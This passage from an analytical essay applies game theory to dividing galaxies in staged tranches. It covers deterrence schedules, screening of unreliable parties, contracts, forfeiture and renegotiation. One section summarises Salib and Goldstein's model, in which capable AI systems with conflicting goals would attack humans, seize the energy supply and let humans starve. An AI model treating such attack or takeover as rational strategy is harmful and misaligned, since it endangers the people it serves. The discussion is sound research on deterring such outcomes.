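| 0.5 | 67% | 5 | 21 |
| 1 | 50% | 7 | 33 |
| 3 | 25% | 17 | 78 |
| 9 | 10% | 44 | 212 |

The last column matters because 1% of five billion galaxies is 50 million, and it is hard to imagine a continuing relationship worth that much. With enough stages, a relationship worth far less is enough. Discounting reduces the stake's growth factor per stage to δ(1 + 1/k). With δ at 0.95 and k at 3, a total of 128 takes 20 stages rather than 17. Growth stops when k reaches δ/(1 − δ), which is also the upper limit on k for an endless schedule.

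These schedules leave no margin for error. If the benefit turns out to be worth 0.9 instead of 1, a party gains by cheating after the last release, the others foresee it, and the threat can fail at every stage back to the first tranche, as if there were no benefit at all. A designer can add a margin by halving the estimate of L, which takes only one more stage if k is 1, and two or three more if k is 3. Allowing for a higher k adds more stages, with the number rising from 7 to 12 if the designer plans for a k of 2 instead of 1.

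The benefit must also have no foreseeable end, or the parties will reason backwards from that end. Mutual defence, a shared communications network, a good reputation with third parties and continuing trade might all qualify, if a violator would lose them. Even a bad conscience could help. In Benoît and Krishna's prisoner's dilemma, it is enough if guilt lowers a party's payoff by 3 when it defects after a long spell of cooperation, because defecting gains only 3. But distance weakens most of these incentives, since parties in different galaxies could exchange little except information and would wait millions of years for a reply.

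### Could trade supply the benefit?

The most developed case for trade as a source of lasting peace concerns humans and AI systems on Earth. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have goals that conflict with human ones. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

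Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AIs the basic private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Courts can enforce a small bargain, such as trading computing power for a new vaccine, though they could not enforce a peace treaty. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

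Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is too optimistic. If δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With daily trades, a party can discount by up to about 20% a year, so the condition is easy to meet. With one trade a year, no number of trades would be enough for a party that discounts by even 0.1% a year.

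They also say in a footnote that peace depends on the trade having no predetermined number of rounds. Yet in their appendix they solve a three-round version in which peace lasts to the end. Honest trade earns 4 a round, or 12 in all, while attacking a peaceful opponent brings 10, which replaces everything the attacker has earned so far. The result depends on that replacement. If the attacker kept its earlier gains, attacking in the third round would leave it with 18 instead of 12. Each side would then expect an attack in the last round and have reason to attack earlier. A violator in space keeps the regions it has already settled, so the three-round result does not carry over, and deterrence depends on the trade still to come.

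Peace is also only one of two equilibria in their model with trade. If either side expects an attack, it does better to attack first. They argue that humans should therefore grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak and granting them requires a sacrifice that shows good faith. Having two equilibria is useful for the last tranche, because the parties can make continued peaceful trade depend on everyone having kept the agreement. But a misunderstanding could also lead them to the equilibrium where both sides attack.

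Many people object that humans may one day have nothing that AIs want to buy. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs will probably become better than humans at every task they value, and that trade in human-owned resources would end once AIs owned them. Their reply relies on comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. An AI short of computing power might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers, and use the computing power it saved for whatever it valued most. The more it could achieve with that computing power, the more the human help would be worth to it.

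Whether an AI has reason to trade with humans depends on what it is short of. If the scarce resource is energy, which humans also need, Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI would do better to seize the power supply and let humans starve. An AI with no effective limits would also have no reason to trade. To delay the point when AIs no longer benefit from trade, Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to improve at some of the tasks humans still do better. They also propose a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, so that an attacker would lose something valuable even if trade had become worthless.

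The concession about energy is serious for a division of space, because energy is much of what the parties are dividing. A party that wanted every star for its energy might use less energy doing any job itself than having humans do it, and human labour would then be worth nothing to it. In the backward calculation, a very small benefit can support a very large division, but if L is zero, the total it supports is also zero. Two states or two AI systems of similar ability might have more to offer each other, at least until each could make everything the other makes.

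## Using early tranches to learn whom to trust

The schedules so far assume that B knows how patient A is and how much A could gain by cheating. In practice B would have to guess, and B could lose a lot by guessing wrong when the largest tranche comes first. With k at 1 and δ at 0.95, the shrinking schedule gives each party 47% of its share on the first day. If A's δ is actually 0.2, A immediately seizes that much again.

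B could use small early tranches to learn what kind of party A is before much is at stake, which economists call screening. Screening can conflict with giving a known party a reason to comply. A known party has more reason to comply when it has a lot to look forward to, but an unreliable party that expects a much larger tranche at the next stage will behave well until that tranche arrives, so B won't expose it early.

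### When an opportunist betrays

Suppose A is an opportunist, meaning a party too impatient for the remainder to deter it all the way through. It will betray B at some stage and only has to choose which. Betraying now gains it k times the current tranche. If it waits one stage, it receives the next tranche and can then gain k times that, but it discounts both. It therefore prefers betraying now to betraying at the next stage if

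k × xₜ ≥ δ × (1 + k) × xₜ₊₁

Suppose k is 1 and the schedule is 1, 4, 15, 40, 20, 10, 5 and so on, continuing to halve, for a total of 100. Without discounting, this schedule meets the compliance condition at every stage, but with no margin from the fourth stage on. The last column of the table shows the present value that an opportunist with a δ of 0.2 expects from waiting one stage and then betraying.

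| Stage | Tranche, and gain from betraying now | Still to come, undiscounted | Value of betraying one stage later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 95 | 6 |
| 3 | 15 | 80 | 16 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 4 |

The opportunist complies three times and then seizes 40. Until then its record is the same as a reliable party's, so B learns nothing from the small tranches. With ten tranches of 10, the opportunist would compare seizing 10 now with gaining 4 by waiting a stage, and would betray B at the first release. B would lose 10 instead of 40, and would learn immediately that the opportunist was unreliable.

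Tranches that rise slowly at first therefore expose bad partners sooner, because the opportunist waits whenever the next tranche is more than k/(δ(1 + k)) times the current one (2.5 times here). If the tranches were 1, 2.4, 5.8, 13.8 and 33.2 before falling, they would take only one stage longer to reach their peak, but the opportunist would betray at the first and get away with 1 unit.

More patient opportunists are harder to expose. At a δ of 0.4 the limit is 1.25, and above 0.5 it is less than 1, so a party that patient would comply throughout any flat or rising stretch. But B can deter such a party instead. The limit is below 1 exactly when k is below δ/(1 − δ), which is also when some endless schedule can deter cheating. Equal tranches therefore expose every party that no schedule could deter, and the holders can deter the others by making the later tranches shrink slowly enough. Halving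 is too fast, since even a party with a δ of 0.95 would cheat at 40, when the remaining tranches are worth only 36 to it. To deter that party, each later tranche would have to be at least 53% of the one before.

Screening also makes reliable parties wait longer for their shares. With that correction, a party with a δ of 0.95 loses about 20% of the value of its share by waiting under the schedule that starts 1, 2.4, 5.8, compared with 5% under the schedule that shrinks from the start. Shorter stages help with enforcement but make screening harder. Halving each stage raises the opportunist's δ from 0.2 to about 0.45, so tranches can grow by only 12% a stage without giving the opportunist a reason to wait. That is a rise of 25% over two short stages, whereas one long stage allowed the tranche to grow two and a half times.

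### The temptation to skip ahead

B could keep the first three tranches at 1 and then jump to 40. This looks like a good test, because an opportunist with a δ of 0.2 values holding out for the 40 at 0.88 today, less than the 1 it gains by betraying immediately.

But suppose A complies after the first tranche. B now knows that A is not this kind of opportunist, so the next two small tranches only waste time, and both parties would prefer to skip to the tranche of 40. If A can foresee this, A effectively faces a schedule of 1 and then 40. Waiting is then worth 16, so even the opportunist complies after the first tranche. The test therefore works only if B will keep to the original schedule even after learning what the first tranche was meant to reveal.

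*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) studies this problem between a principal, such as a manager, and an agent, such as a new employee. In each period the principal chooses the scale of a project, and the agent then cooperates or betrays. Cooperation earns both of them an amount proportional to the scale. Betrayal ends the relationship and gives the agent a lump sum and the principal a loss, both also proportional to the scale. The agent knows how large its lump sum would be, but the principal knows only how likely each possible size is. A "good" agent values cooperating at full scale forever at least as highly as the lump sum it could take at that scale. A "bad" agent prefers the lump sum, so it will eventually betray.

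This game has many equilibria. In one, every bad agent betrays in the first period, and the scale then climbs slowly for almost 30 periods even though the principal already knows that the agent is good. In another, the bad agents all wait until the project reaches full scale, and the principal would rather keep the project at its current scale than take the last step. Hua and Watson exclude both by requiring that the principal never gain by skipping ahead or stalling. As the periods become very short, only one path with any cooperation is left.

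On that path the scale starts low and rises until the last bad agent has betrayed, then stays at its maximum. The most tempted agents betray first, each when a larger scale later would no longer make up for the delay. The bad agents who remain are less tempted and more willing to wait, so the scale has to grow ever more slowly to get them to betray.

Hua and Watson's equations imply that the scale closely tracks the principal's confidence. The scale, as a fraction of its maximum, is p^(1 + rc), where p is the probability that the agent is good given that it has not betrayed so far, r is the discount rate, and c is the principal's loss from a betrayal at full scale.

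In one of the paper's examples, a third of agents are good and the discount rate is 10% per unit of time, taken here as a year. A bad agent's lump sum is then worth between 10 and 30 years of full-scale earnings. Under the paper's formulas, the project starts at 30% of full scale and reaches 55% after 11 years, 90% after 33 years and 100% only after about 83 years. If only a fifth of agents are good, it starts at 17% and takes about 149 years to reach full scale. Most of that time is spent weeding out agents who are only just bad. If there is no gap between the worst good agents and the least bad ones, the weeding out never finishes.

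The principal can cooperate with good agents however rare they are, as long as it can start small enough. If it had to choose between full scale and nothing, it could not cooperate at all when good agents were too rare.

A principal that could bind itself might prefer a different path. If it loses more from a betrayal than even the most tempted agent would gain, its best path is the one where every bad agent betrays in the first period. Watson (1999), in *Starting Small and Commitment*, likewise finds that when both partners are unsure of each other, the bad ones separate from the good ones quickly on the most efficient paths. In a division of space, B loses whatever A seizes and also bears losses from any fighting, so it has a reason to want opportunists exposed early.

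It is less clear how B could bind itself to the schedule. Requiring A's consent to any change would not help, because, as Hua and Watson point out, every type of agent welcomes a skip ahead that the principal wants. Other holders, who have less to gain from moving faster, would have to be the ones to refuse such changes.

Hua and Watson's project can also run at full scale forever. With a finite stock of galaxies, their path would cover only the early part of the schedule, when tranches grow, and later tranches would have to shrink.

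### When both sides are unsure

In Hua and Watson's model, the agent faces no risk of betrayal by the principal, whereas A and B can each betray the other. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), the stakes rise faster and bad partners reveal themselves sooner when both sides are uncertain about each other. This makes sense because an opportunist that waits for a bigger prize may be betrayed first.

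*Essays on The Theory of Bargaining and Economics of Matching Platforms* (Park 2022) includes a chapter, written with the political scientist Robert Trager, on such mutual tests between states. Two states face first a test and then a main issue. Each privately knows how much a conflict would hurt it, and states that would be hurt little prefer to defect even against a cooperative partner. A state that cooperates in the test risks a surprise defection by the other, so only a state that hopes to gain something on the main issue will cooperate.

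A test of the right size can separate the two groups perfectly. The ratio of its stakes to those of the main issue must equal the odds that a state is willing to cooperate. If one state in five is willing, the odds are 1 to 4, so the test should be a quarter as important as the main issue. If seven in ten are willing, it should be more than twice as important. The test must be larger when most states are trustworthy because cooperating in a small one then carries so little risk that untrustworthy states will do it too.

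Park gives an example in which seven in ten states are willing. With a test 0.6 times as important as the main issue, only 10% of states defect in the test, and another 30% pass it and defect afterwards, some of them purely out of fear of the others. With a test 2.2 times as important, 29% defect in the test and about 1% later. Yet the willing states do slightly better on average with the small test (0.201 against 0.198, where winning a conflict is worth 1), because the large one exposes them to more defections at higher stakes. Identifying defectors early therefore helps only up to a point, and where most parties are reliable, B may do better to accept a test that reveals little.

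In Park's three-stage version, if a surprise defection gains somewhat more than cooperation does, it is best for the stakes to rise and then fall. If it gains much more, it is best to start with the largest issue. Without bargaining, the ratio of the second stage's stakes to the first's is always at least as large as the ratio of the third's to the second's, which agrees with Hua and Watson's result that growth should slow down.

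Bargaining makes such tests less reliable. A state that shows how much it fears conflict also shows that it would accept a worse deal, so some trustworthy states will defect to look tough. Park finds that, with bargaining, no test can both sort the states immediately and get every willing state to cooperate. A and B could avoid much of this problem by fixing the size of their shares before the first release, so that cooperating early doesn't leave either with a smaller share later.

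### Partners who can start again elsewhere

Forfeiture does little to deter a cheat who can find a new partner the next day. Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, shows that cooperation can still survive if every new relationship begins with a period of low payoffs, because anyone who cheats and leaves has to go through that period again with somebody else.

The weakness is similar to the temptation to skip ahead. If everyone else insists on the bond, two new partners can already trust each other not to leave, and both would gain by doing without it. Kranton finds that this temptation disappears if each is unsure enough about how much the other values the future, because they then need the early period to find out. Screening supports enforcement here by giving the parties their own reason to start small.

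A party to the division of space cannot find other galaxies to divide, but it might join a rival group of states, or return under a new name if the holders admit newcomers to later rounds. A slow start alone would not deter that. On the schedule with a peak of 40, a party that cheated at the peak would forfeit 40 units but gain a claim on 100 if it could return as a newcomer with a full share. The holders would have to recognise returning violators, or keep a newcomer's whole share below what an existing party stands to lose.

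### What a good record proves

Hua and Watson assume the agent's type is fixed before the relationship begins. But over centuries, A is unlikely to stay the same party in any sense that matters to B. Governments fall, companies change owners, and the people or systems in charge may come to want different things.

Suppose half of all possible leaderships are opportunists, and any opportunist reveals itself at its first opportunity under a flat schedule. Suppose also that A has a 10% chance of changing leadership between one stage and the next. After a good stage, B knows that the current leadership is reliable, but there is a 5% chance that an opportunist will be in charge at the next stage. After ten good stages the chance is still 5%, so B has no more reason to trust A at the next stage than it had after one. If the tranches have grown, B also has more at risk.

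A long record is more informative when B doesn't know how stable A is. *Starting Small in Free Trade Agreements* (Onder 2009) models a government that is unsure how prone its trading partner is to political shocks. The government starts with an agreement on a few goods and widens it as its opinion of the partner improves. Suppose, for example, that A's chance of an upheaval at each stage is either 1% or 20%, and B at first considers the two equally likely. One stage without an upheaval raises the probability that A is the stable kind to only 55%, but ten raise it to 89%.

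Turnover also weakens the incentives of leaders who are reliable now. If a leader cares only about tranches released while in office, a 10% chance of losing office before each release lowers a δ of 0.95 to about 0.86. A leader who is sure to be gone by the next release has nothing to forfeit, even if the country is still due to receive more. The holders could treat a new leadership as a new partner and go back to small tranches for a while. That would slow the division and give a party good reason to conceal who was really in charge.

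Abilities can change as well. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, consider buyers who place a trial order with a firm in a developing country to find out whether it could handle a large one. The buyer hopes the supplier is capable, but B worries about the other party becoming more capable, because the skills needed to build and launch probes also help in seizing territory.

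Even without such a change, success at low stakes is weak evidence of what will happen at high stakes. In Halac's (2013) model of consultants and their clients, the two sides start with low-risk projects and move on to riskier ones as their relationship strengthens. The chance of a breakup falls over time but may jump when they take on a riskier project.

If A's ability to cheat grows from one stage to the next, even equal tranches can fail to expose an opportunist. With a δ of 0.2 and a k that rises from 1 to 5 by the second stage, waiting to betray at the second stage is worth 1.2 times as much to A as betraying at the first. To expose A at the first stage, the holders would have to make the second tranche less than 83% of the first. A growing k can also lead a party that was never pretending to betray. If A's δ is 0.9, some schedule can deter it as long as k stays below 9. Once k passes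 9, no schedule can, and A's good record only shows how it behaved when it had less to gain from cheating.

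## Writing a contract that is released in stages

No contract can list every event that may occur over centuries and what should follow from each. A party to the agreement may come under new leaders, for example, or become better able to cheat. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves some later terms or contingencies unsettled. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, imagines a contract that IBM and Microsoft might have written in 1980. Ideally, it would have covered the rise of the internet and the chance that Microsoft would dominate operating systems, but the future was too unclear for anyone to write those clauses.

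Gaps in a contract lead to hold-up, where one side can demand better terms once the other has made an investment it can't recover. Suppose A spends 6 units building probes for a tranche worth 10, and the probes are useless for anything else. B then refuses its consent unless A gives up half the tranche. A agrees, because 5 units are better than none, but it has lost 1 unit overall. If A had expected this, it would not have built the probes.

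When parties divide space, the largest investment a party makes may be to keep to the schedule and give up the chance to race for everything. After a few decades it may be too late to start racing, and the others can then ask for more.

Hart argues that people who cannot settle a future decision in advance can still agree on who will make it. The designer of a staged division has to choose which later terms to fix now, who decides whether to release the resources held back, and what happens to a forfeited share. Investors face similar choices when they fund a company in rounds, and economists have studied their contracts closely.

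### Borrowers, investors and builders

*A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1994) considers an entrepreneur who borrows money for a project but can walk away from it at any time. If the entrepreneur does, the lender gets the project's assets and can either put them to another use or bargain over a new contract. The entrepreneur therefore cannot credibly promise to repay more than the lender would get in this way.

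In an example from an earlier version, Hart and Moore (1991), a project earns 10 in each of three periods, while its assets would earn only 4 a period without the entrepreneur. After a default, the entrepreneur and the lender would split the remaining earnings equally, so the entrepreneur can credibly promise at most 5 a period, or 15 in total. If the project cost 20, an entrepreneur without savings could not borrow enough to start it, even though it would earn 30. If the assets were worth 6 a period to the lender, the limit would rise to 18.

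The project's assets correspond to the remainder, because the entrepreneur must make each payment before using them for another period. But this depends on the law giving the lender control of the assets after a default. In space, a violator keeps the regions it has settled and needs nobody's help to use them, so a promise secured on those regions is worth nothing. Hart and Moore contrast their model with Bulow and Rogoff's model of lending between countries, in which the creditor can respond to a default only by blockading the debtor's trade. B would be in much the same position as that creditor, except that it has no trade to block.

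Neher's *Staged Financing* (1999) explains why investors pay in rounds. An entrepreneur who receives all the money upfront can renegotiate the investor's claim downwards, because the investor has nothing left to withhold. If the money comes in stages, the early rounds pay for assets that serve as collateral for the later ones. The remainder here is the money not yet paid out.

The best plan in Neher's model has a finite number of rounds that eventually get larger, because the collateral strengthens the investor's position over time. Giving A a tranche of space would strengthen A rather than B, unless B could take it back. Growing tranches might still make sense while all of A's settlements are in the solar system, where B could threaten them.

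*A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) describes investors who commit to stop funding a firm if it performs poorly. The next round of funding is the remainder, and the fear of losing it gives managers a reason to do well. But the threat also gives rivals a reason to make the firm do badly, because that could drive it out of the market. The best contract therefore makes the threat somewhat milder, which deters rivals but weakens the managers' incentives.

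The investor and the rival are separate people in this model. In a division of space, the holders would often be both, judging A's conduct while competing with A. There would also be no court to hold them to their commitment.

*A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) models a sale with no courts to enforce payment. A seller builds something that the buyer can enjoy without paying for it. If the seller has to finish building before being paid, it builds nothing. But it can build in instalments and stop if the buyer fails to pay for one, so the buyer pays for each instalment to avoid losing the rest. As in the schedules for dividing space, there can be no known last instalment, and the instalments have to shrink.

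In their numerical example, the relationship has a 10% chance of breaking down after each instalment. Even so, the first instalment secures 70% of the greatest possible gain, and the first five secure 91%. Some American public authorities buy building work in a similar way, using "indefinite delivery" contracts that let either side end the process after any stage. These contracts have covered passenger rail in Atlanta and housing renovation in Baltimore.

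Pitchford and Snyder's result depends on inspection being free. If each stage has a fixed cost, the gains from continuing eventually fall below it. The parties can then foresee a last stage, so cooperation unravels. In the numerical example, the expected gain from continuing after the tenth instalment is less than 2% of the total, so even a small cost would cause this. Inspecting launch sites and settlements would cost something, so the holders would need a lasting benefit to protect the last tranche. Pitchford and Snyder add that a little generosity may also prevent the unravelling, for example if the seller will hammer in the last nail for free.

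Of the four models, this one is the closest to a world without an enforcer, but its seller withholds its own future work, which the buyer cannot take by force. In a division of space, the galaxies already exist, so a party that can reach them does not need B to produce them.

### Which later terms to fix now

The parties could divide only part of the resources now and negotiate over the rest later. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers this for a deal between the United States and China. The first agreement might cover only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and commit both sides to negotiate again near the end of that period. This reduces the risk that either side signs away too much early on, when it may be unsure how its values and decision-making will change and its leaders may not yet trust AI advice.

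The essay cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a precedent. The treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. Forethought suggests that this provision arguably made the treaty feasible.

But a review date is different from an expiry date. The Antarctic Treaty remained in force after the 30 years were up, so a government that wanted different terms had to persuade the others. If an agreement expires, the parties have no old terms to fall back on. Forethought warns that whichever party is stronger at that point will get better terms, and that both parties may race to strengthen their bargaining positions before each new round. The original deal might then break down before it expires.

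Leaving later tranches to be negotiated could badly weaken enforcement. Suppose A and B fix only the first five tranches, each of which gives each party 10 units. They will later divide the other 100 units in proportion to what each then holds. If both comply, each holds 50 units when the talks begin and receives another 50. If A seizes 5 units from B just before the talks, it holds 55 to B's 45 and receives 55 of the next 100, so the theft gains it 10 units in total. If the contract had fixed all ten tranches and made A's later ones conditional on compliance, A would have gained 5 units from the same theft and lost 50.

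Like a tranche awarded by open competition, a vague later tranche gives A only a weak incentive to comply, because A cannot tell how much of it depends on good behaviour. Uncertainty about what a tranche contains matters much less. If A is sure to receive half of an unexplored region by complying, and none of it otherwise, it has a good reason to comply even though nobody knows what the region is worth.

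A designer should fix the shares and the penalties at the start and leave exact boundaries until later. When a stage falls due, the parties could settle a boundary by having one divide the region in two and the other choose first.

An example from Forethought gives another reason to fix the shares early. In it, one of two powers will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both powers value each tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. If the odds are even, each would prefer any guaranteed share above 100 units to taking its chances, so both would accept almost any split. If one power has a 99% chance of winning, it will insist on at least 91% of the total. Both will accept an even split only while each has between about an 8%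 and a 92% chance of winning.

The drawback is that the parties may lock in the wrong shares. To guard against this in private deals, Forethought suggests a clause that voids the deal if an AI model chosen in advance later finds it badly conceived. Such a clause would be dangerous in a staged division, because a party that wanted to leave, or to keep someone else's share, could always argue that the original terms were a mistake.

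The contract would be safer if the parties could change its terms by unanimous agreement and the old schedule kept running when they couldn't agree. If releases stopped whenever talks failed, the party that needed them least could hold out for a larger share. Nobody gains by stalling when releases continue on the old terms, though a party strong enough to ignore the contract could still demand a new one.

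### Who decides on release

Hart uses a model by Aghion and Bolton to show why it matters who makes a decision. In one of his examples, an entrepreneur receives 10% of a project's returns and gets personal satisfaction worth $100 from keeping it going. If closing the project would save $200, closing it would be better overall, but the entrepreneur would keep it open because only $20 of the loss would fall on them. If closing it would save only $80, keeping it open would be better, but an investor in charge would close it. Since neither of them should always decide, Aghion and Bolton conclude that control should depend on events that both can observe.

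Much the same is true of releasing a tranche. A wants its tranche whether or not it has complied, and B may prefer to withhold it either way, especially if B would receive whatever A loses.

Venture capitalists, who fund young companies, often make control depend on results. Hart describes a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of 213 investments in 119 companies. The investors might gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and the founders might earn a larger share of the returns if regulators approved a product. Investors took full control of companies that did badly and gave up most of their control over those that did very well.

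The holders could follow this pattern by releasing the resources automatically as long as A passes tests that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as an inspection of its launch sites. They would vote only if A failed a test. This would limit hold-up, because B could not demand concessions for consent that A did not need.

But a venture capitalist can go to court to replace a board, and accountants can measure a company's earnings. If B refused to recognise an automatic release, A could only settle the region anyway and hope that the other parties took its side. The tests may also miss what matters, since a party could pass every inspection of its known launch sites while building another one in secret.

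The voting rule also matters when there are more than two parties. If every release needs unanimous consent, each party can demand a payment for its vote. If a simple majority can block a release, most of the parties can combine to take another party's share. Releasing the tranche unless, say, three-quarters of the parties object would reduce both problems, but a violator would then need only a few allies to escape punishment.

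### Where a forfeited share goes

Even if everyone agrees that A has cheated, the others may prefer to forgive it, because they would lose their own later tranches if all releases stopped. In the earlier example of ten equal tranches, with δ at 0.9, B would have to give up 55 units to punish a theft of 5 units after the first release.

B might at first refuse to forgive A and bargain for better terms. But if the two are equally strong and would both lose everything without a deal, they may well end up dividing the remainder equally, as they originally planned. A then loses only from the delay while they argue. If the delay lasts one stage, A loses about 5.5 units after the first release, slightly more than A stole. After the third release, A loses only 4.7 units, which is less than A stole, so A gains by cheating.

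In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) doubt that players would carry out a punishment that hurts them both. Players who believe they can cooperate are unlikely to give up cooperation forever because one of them once cheated. They therefore look for agreements that are renegotiation-proof. In the basic version, an agreement fails if it could put the players in a position that both like less than another position the same agreement could put them in, because they would switch to the better one. A plan to stop all releases fails this test because both parties would rather go back to the schedule.

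A punishment can pass the test if the victim does at least as well during it as under normal cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cheater can do penance by cooperating for a while as the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. If the cheater refuses, the penance starts over. The victim benefits from the penance, so it has no reason to cut it short. The cheater accepts the penance because mutual cooperation resumes afterward.

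Van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) disproved Farrell's conjecture that renegotiation would rule out any cooperation in this game. It did so by constructing equilibria in which the punisher benefits. If the players are patient enough, these equilibria can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Farrell and Maskin find that renegotiation does limit cooperation in many other games, though their results cover only two players.

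Members of a price-fixing cartel have a similar problem. As *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) explains, a price war hurts every firm in the cartel, so when one cheats, the others will be tempted to ignore it. If the cheat has to pay its competitors a fine, they gain from punishing it. But the cheat will pay only if refusing would bring a punishment that works without its cooperation. Forfeiture has an advantage over a fine because A doesn't have to hand anything over. The others only have to keep A out of the regions in its later tranches, which it has not yet received.

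How much B gains or loses by punishing A depends on what happens to A's share. The table gives today's values just after the first release and assumes that A cannot interfere with the punishment.

| After A's violation | A loses | B gains by punishing A |
|---|---|---|
| All releases stop | 55 | −55 |
| B's releases continue, and nobody settles A's share | 55 | 0 |
| B's releases continue, and newcomers receive A's share | 55 | 0 |
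| B receives A's whole share | 55 | 55 |
| B receives A's next tranche, and then the schedule resumes | 9 | 9 |

If B neither gains nor loses when A forfeits its share, A can probably persuade B to forgive it by offering B part of the share A would get back. Newcomers would object if the contract had promised them that share, but without a vote they could do little to stop the deal. If B receives A's whole share, B already has everything A could offer. Giving forfeited shares to compliant parties therefore makes the threat much more believable.

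It also gives them a reason to make false accusations, because B gains the same 55 units whether A is guilty or the other holders merely believe it is. Suppose an accuser loses its own remaining tranches if its charge is found to be false. With only two claims at stake, B risks 55 units to gain 55, so B gains on average from a false accusation that has more than an even chance of success. If there are ten equal parties and the nine others share whatever one forfeits, a single accuser gains only about 6 units and would need more than a 90% chance of success.

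B might also provoke A into a real violation, much as the rivals in Bolton and Scharfstein's model try to make a firm fail. As in their solution, a milder penalty would reduce B's reward for doing so. Taking only A's next tranche cuts the reward from 55 units to 9, which is still more than the 5 that A gained. But this penalty deters only a party with a k below 0.9, whereas taking all nine tranches deters one with a k of up to 5.5.

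A milder penalty also leaves A a reason to stop after one theft, which the contract no longer gives it once it has forfeited its whole share. If A loses only its next tranche, it still has eight to come, and the holders can take another if it cheats again. Each penalty would have to exceed the gain from that theft, so this is possible only if the schedule holds back more than the minimum.

### Whether the holders will keep their promise

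A complies because it expects the holders to release its later tranches. If the holders are likely to invent a reason to keep those tranches, A has less to lose by cheating. A 10% chance at each release that the holders will cut A off permanently lowers A's δ as much as a 10% chance of losing office lowers a leader's. If δ was 0.95 before, the highest k that any endless schedule can deter falls from 19 to about 6.

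Employers can face a similar temptation. In *Why Is There Mandatory Retirement?*, Lazear (1979) argued that firms may pay workers less than they produce early in their careers and more than they produce later. This gives workers a reason not to shirk, because if they were fired they would lose the higher pay still to come. But the firm can save money by dismissing older workers on a pretext. It is deterred mainly by the risk to its reputation, since it will need to hire young workers who believe it will pay them later.

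Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed that officials such as police officers post a bond when they are hired. They would earn income on it while they worked and get it back when they retired, unless they were dismissed for misconduct. The employer would have a reason to find misconduct if it could keep the forfeited bond, but not if it had to give the bond to somebody else.

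Holders who divide the universe would need a good reputation less than Lazear's firm does, because they would not be hiring. Their reputation would matter mainly to the other parties still waiting for tranches. If nine parties convict A when it is innocent, each gains about 6 units, and A can do little alone to stop them. But each of the nine then has to worry about being convicted next and losing its own 55 units. That fear may be A's best protection while the remainder is large, but it weakens as the remainder shrinks, and it does not protect A against a stable majority whose members trust one another.

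With two parties, the protection is more direct, because B is waiting for tranches too. If B keeps A's nine tranches on a false charge, A can refuse consent to B's nine. B would then gain 55 units and lose 55, so it has no reason to try. This holds only if A's refusal keeps B out of those regions. If B can settle them anyway, it ends up with both shares.

Holding back less also reduces the holders' temptation to cheat A. With k at 0.5 and δ at 0.95, the fastest-shrinking schedule leaves 35% of A's share with the holders after the first stage, while ten equal tranches leave 90%. The extra 55% gives A more to lose, but also gives the holders more to gain by cheating. Tranches that start small to expose opportunists have the same drawback, so they suit A only if it has good reason to trust the holders.

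Separating the judges from the beneficiaries would deal with both false accusations and the problem of forgiving violations too easily. If A steals from B, the contract could give A's forfeited tranches to B but leave the verdict to C and D, whose own shares stay the same whatever they decide. B would not want to forgive A, and C and D would gain nothing by wrongly convicting A. However, this only works if C and D have no stake in the dispute, and with hundreds of millions of galaxies at issue, both A and B would have enough to bribe them.

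## Keeping the remainder out of a violator's reach

A violator that has forfeited its claim on the remainder could, if it is strong enough, fight for the resources that the others refuse to release rather than go without them.

Suppose A can fight B for everything still held back. Write W for the whole remainder, counting both parties' later tranches, and s for the fraction of it that A is due. A wins the fight with probability p and pays a cost c either way. The winner takes all of W, and each side keeps what it has already settled. A can expect sW if it sticks to the schedule and pW − c if it fights, so it leaves the remainder alone only if

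(p − s) × W ≤ c

Suppose A and B are equally strong when they agree to divide 100 units equally. A then makes a military breakthrough that raises its chance of winning, p, to 0.6. Fighting would use up 5 of A's units. If the breakthrough comes when W is 90, A's advantage is worth 0.1 × 90 = 9 units, so it fights. If W is down to 40, the advantage is worth only 4 units and the deal holds. B's chance of winning is now 0.4. If fighting would also use up 5 of B's units, B would lose 14 units on average by starting a fight when W is 90, and 9 when W is 40. A larger remainder therefore gives a party more reason to fight if its p is above s, and more reason to comply if its p is below s.

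### What a violator can really lose

A party that has forfeited its whole share has nothing more to lose by fighting, so it will fight whenever pW is greater than c. With even odds and W at 90, A would pay 5 for an expected 45. This limits how much forfeiture can hurt it. However large the share it forfeits, A never loses more than

c + (s − p) × W

because it would fight rather than accept a bigger loss. The table gives this limit when s is 0.5 and c is 5.

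| A's chance of winning | Most A can lose, W = 90 | Most A can lose, W = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
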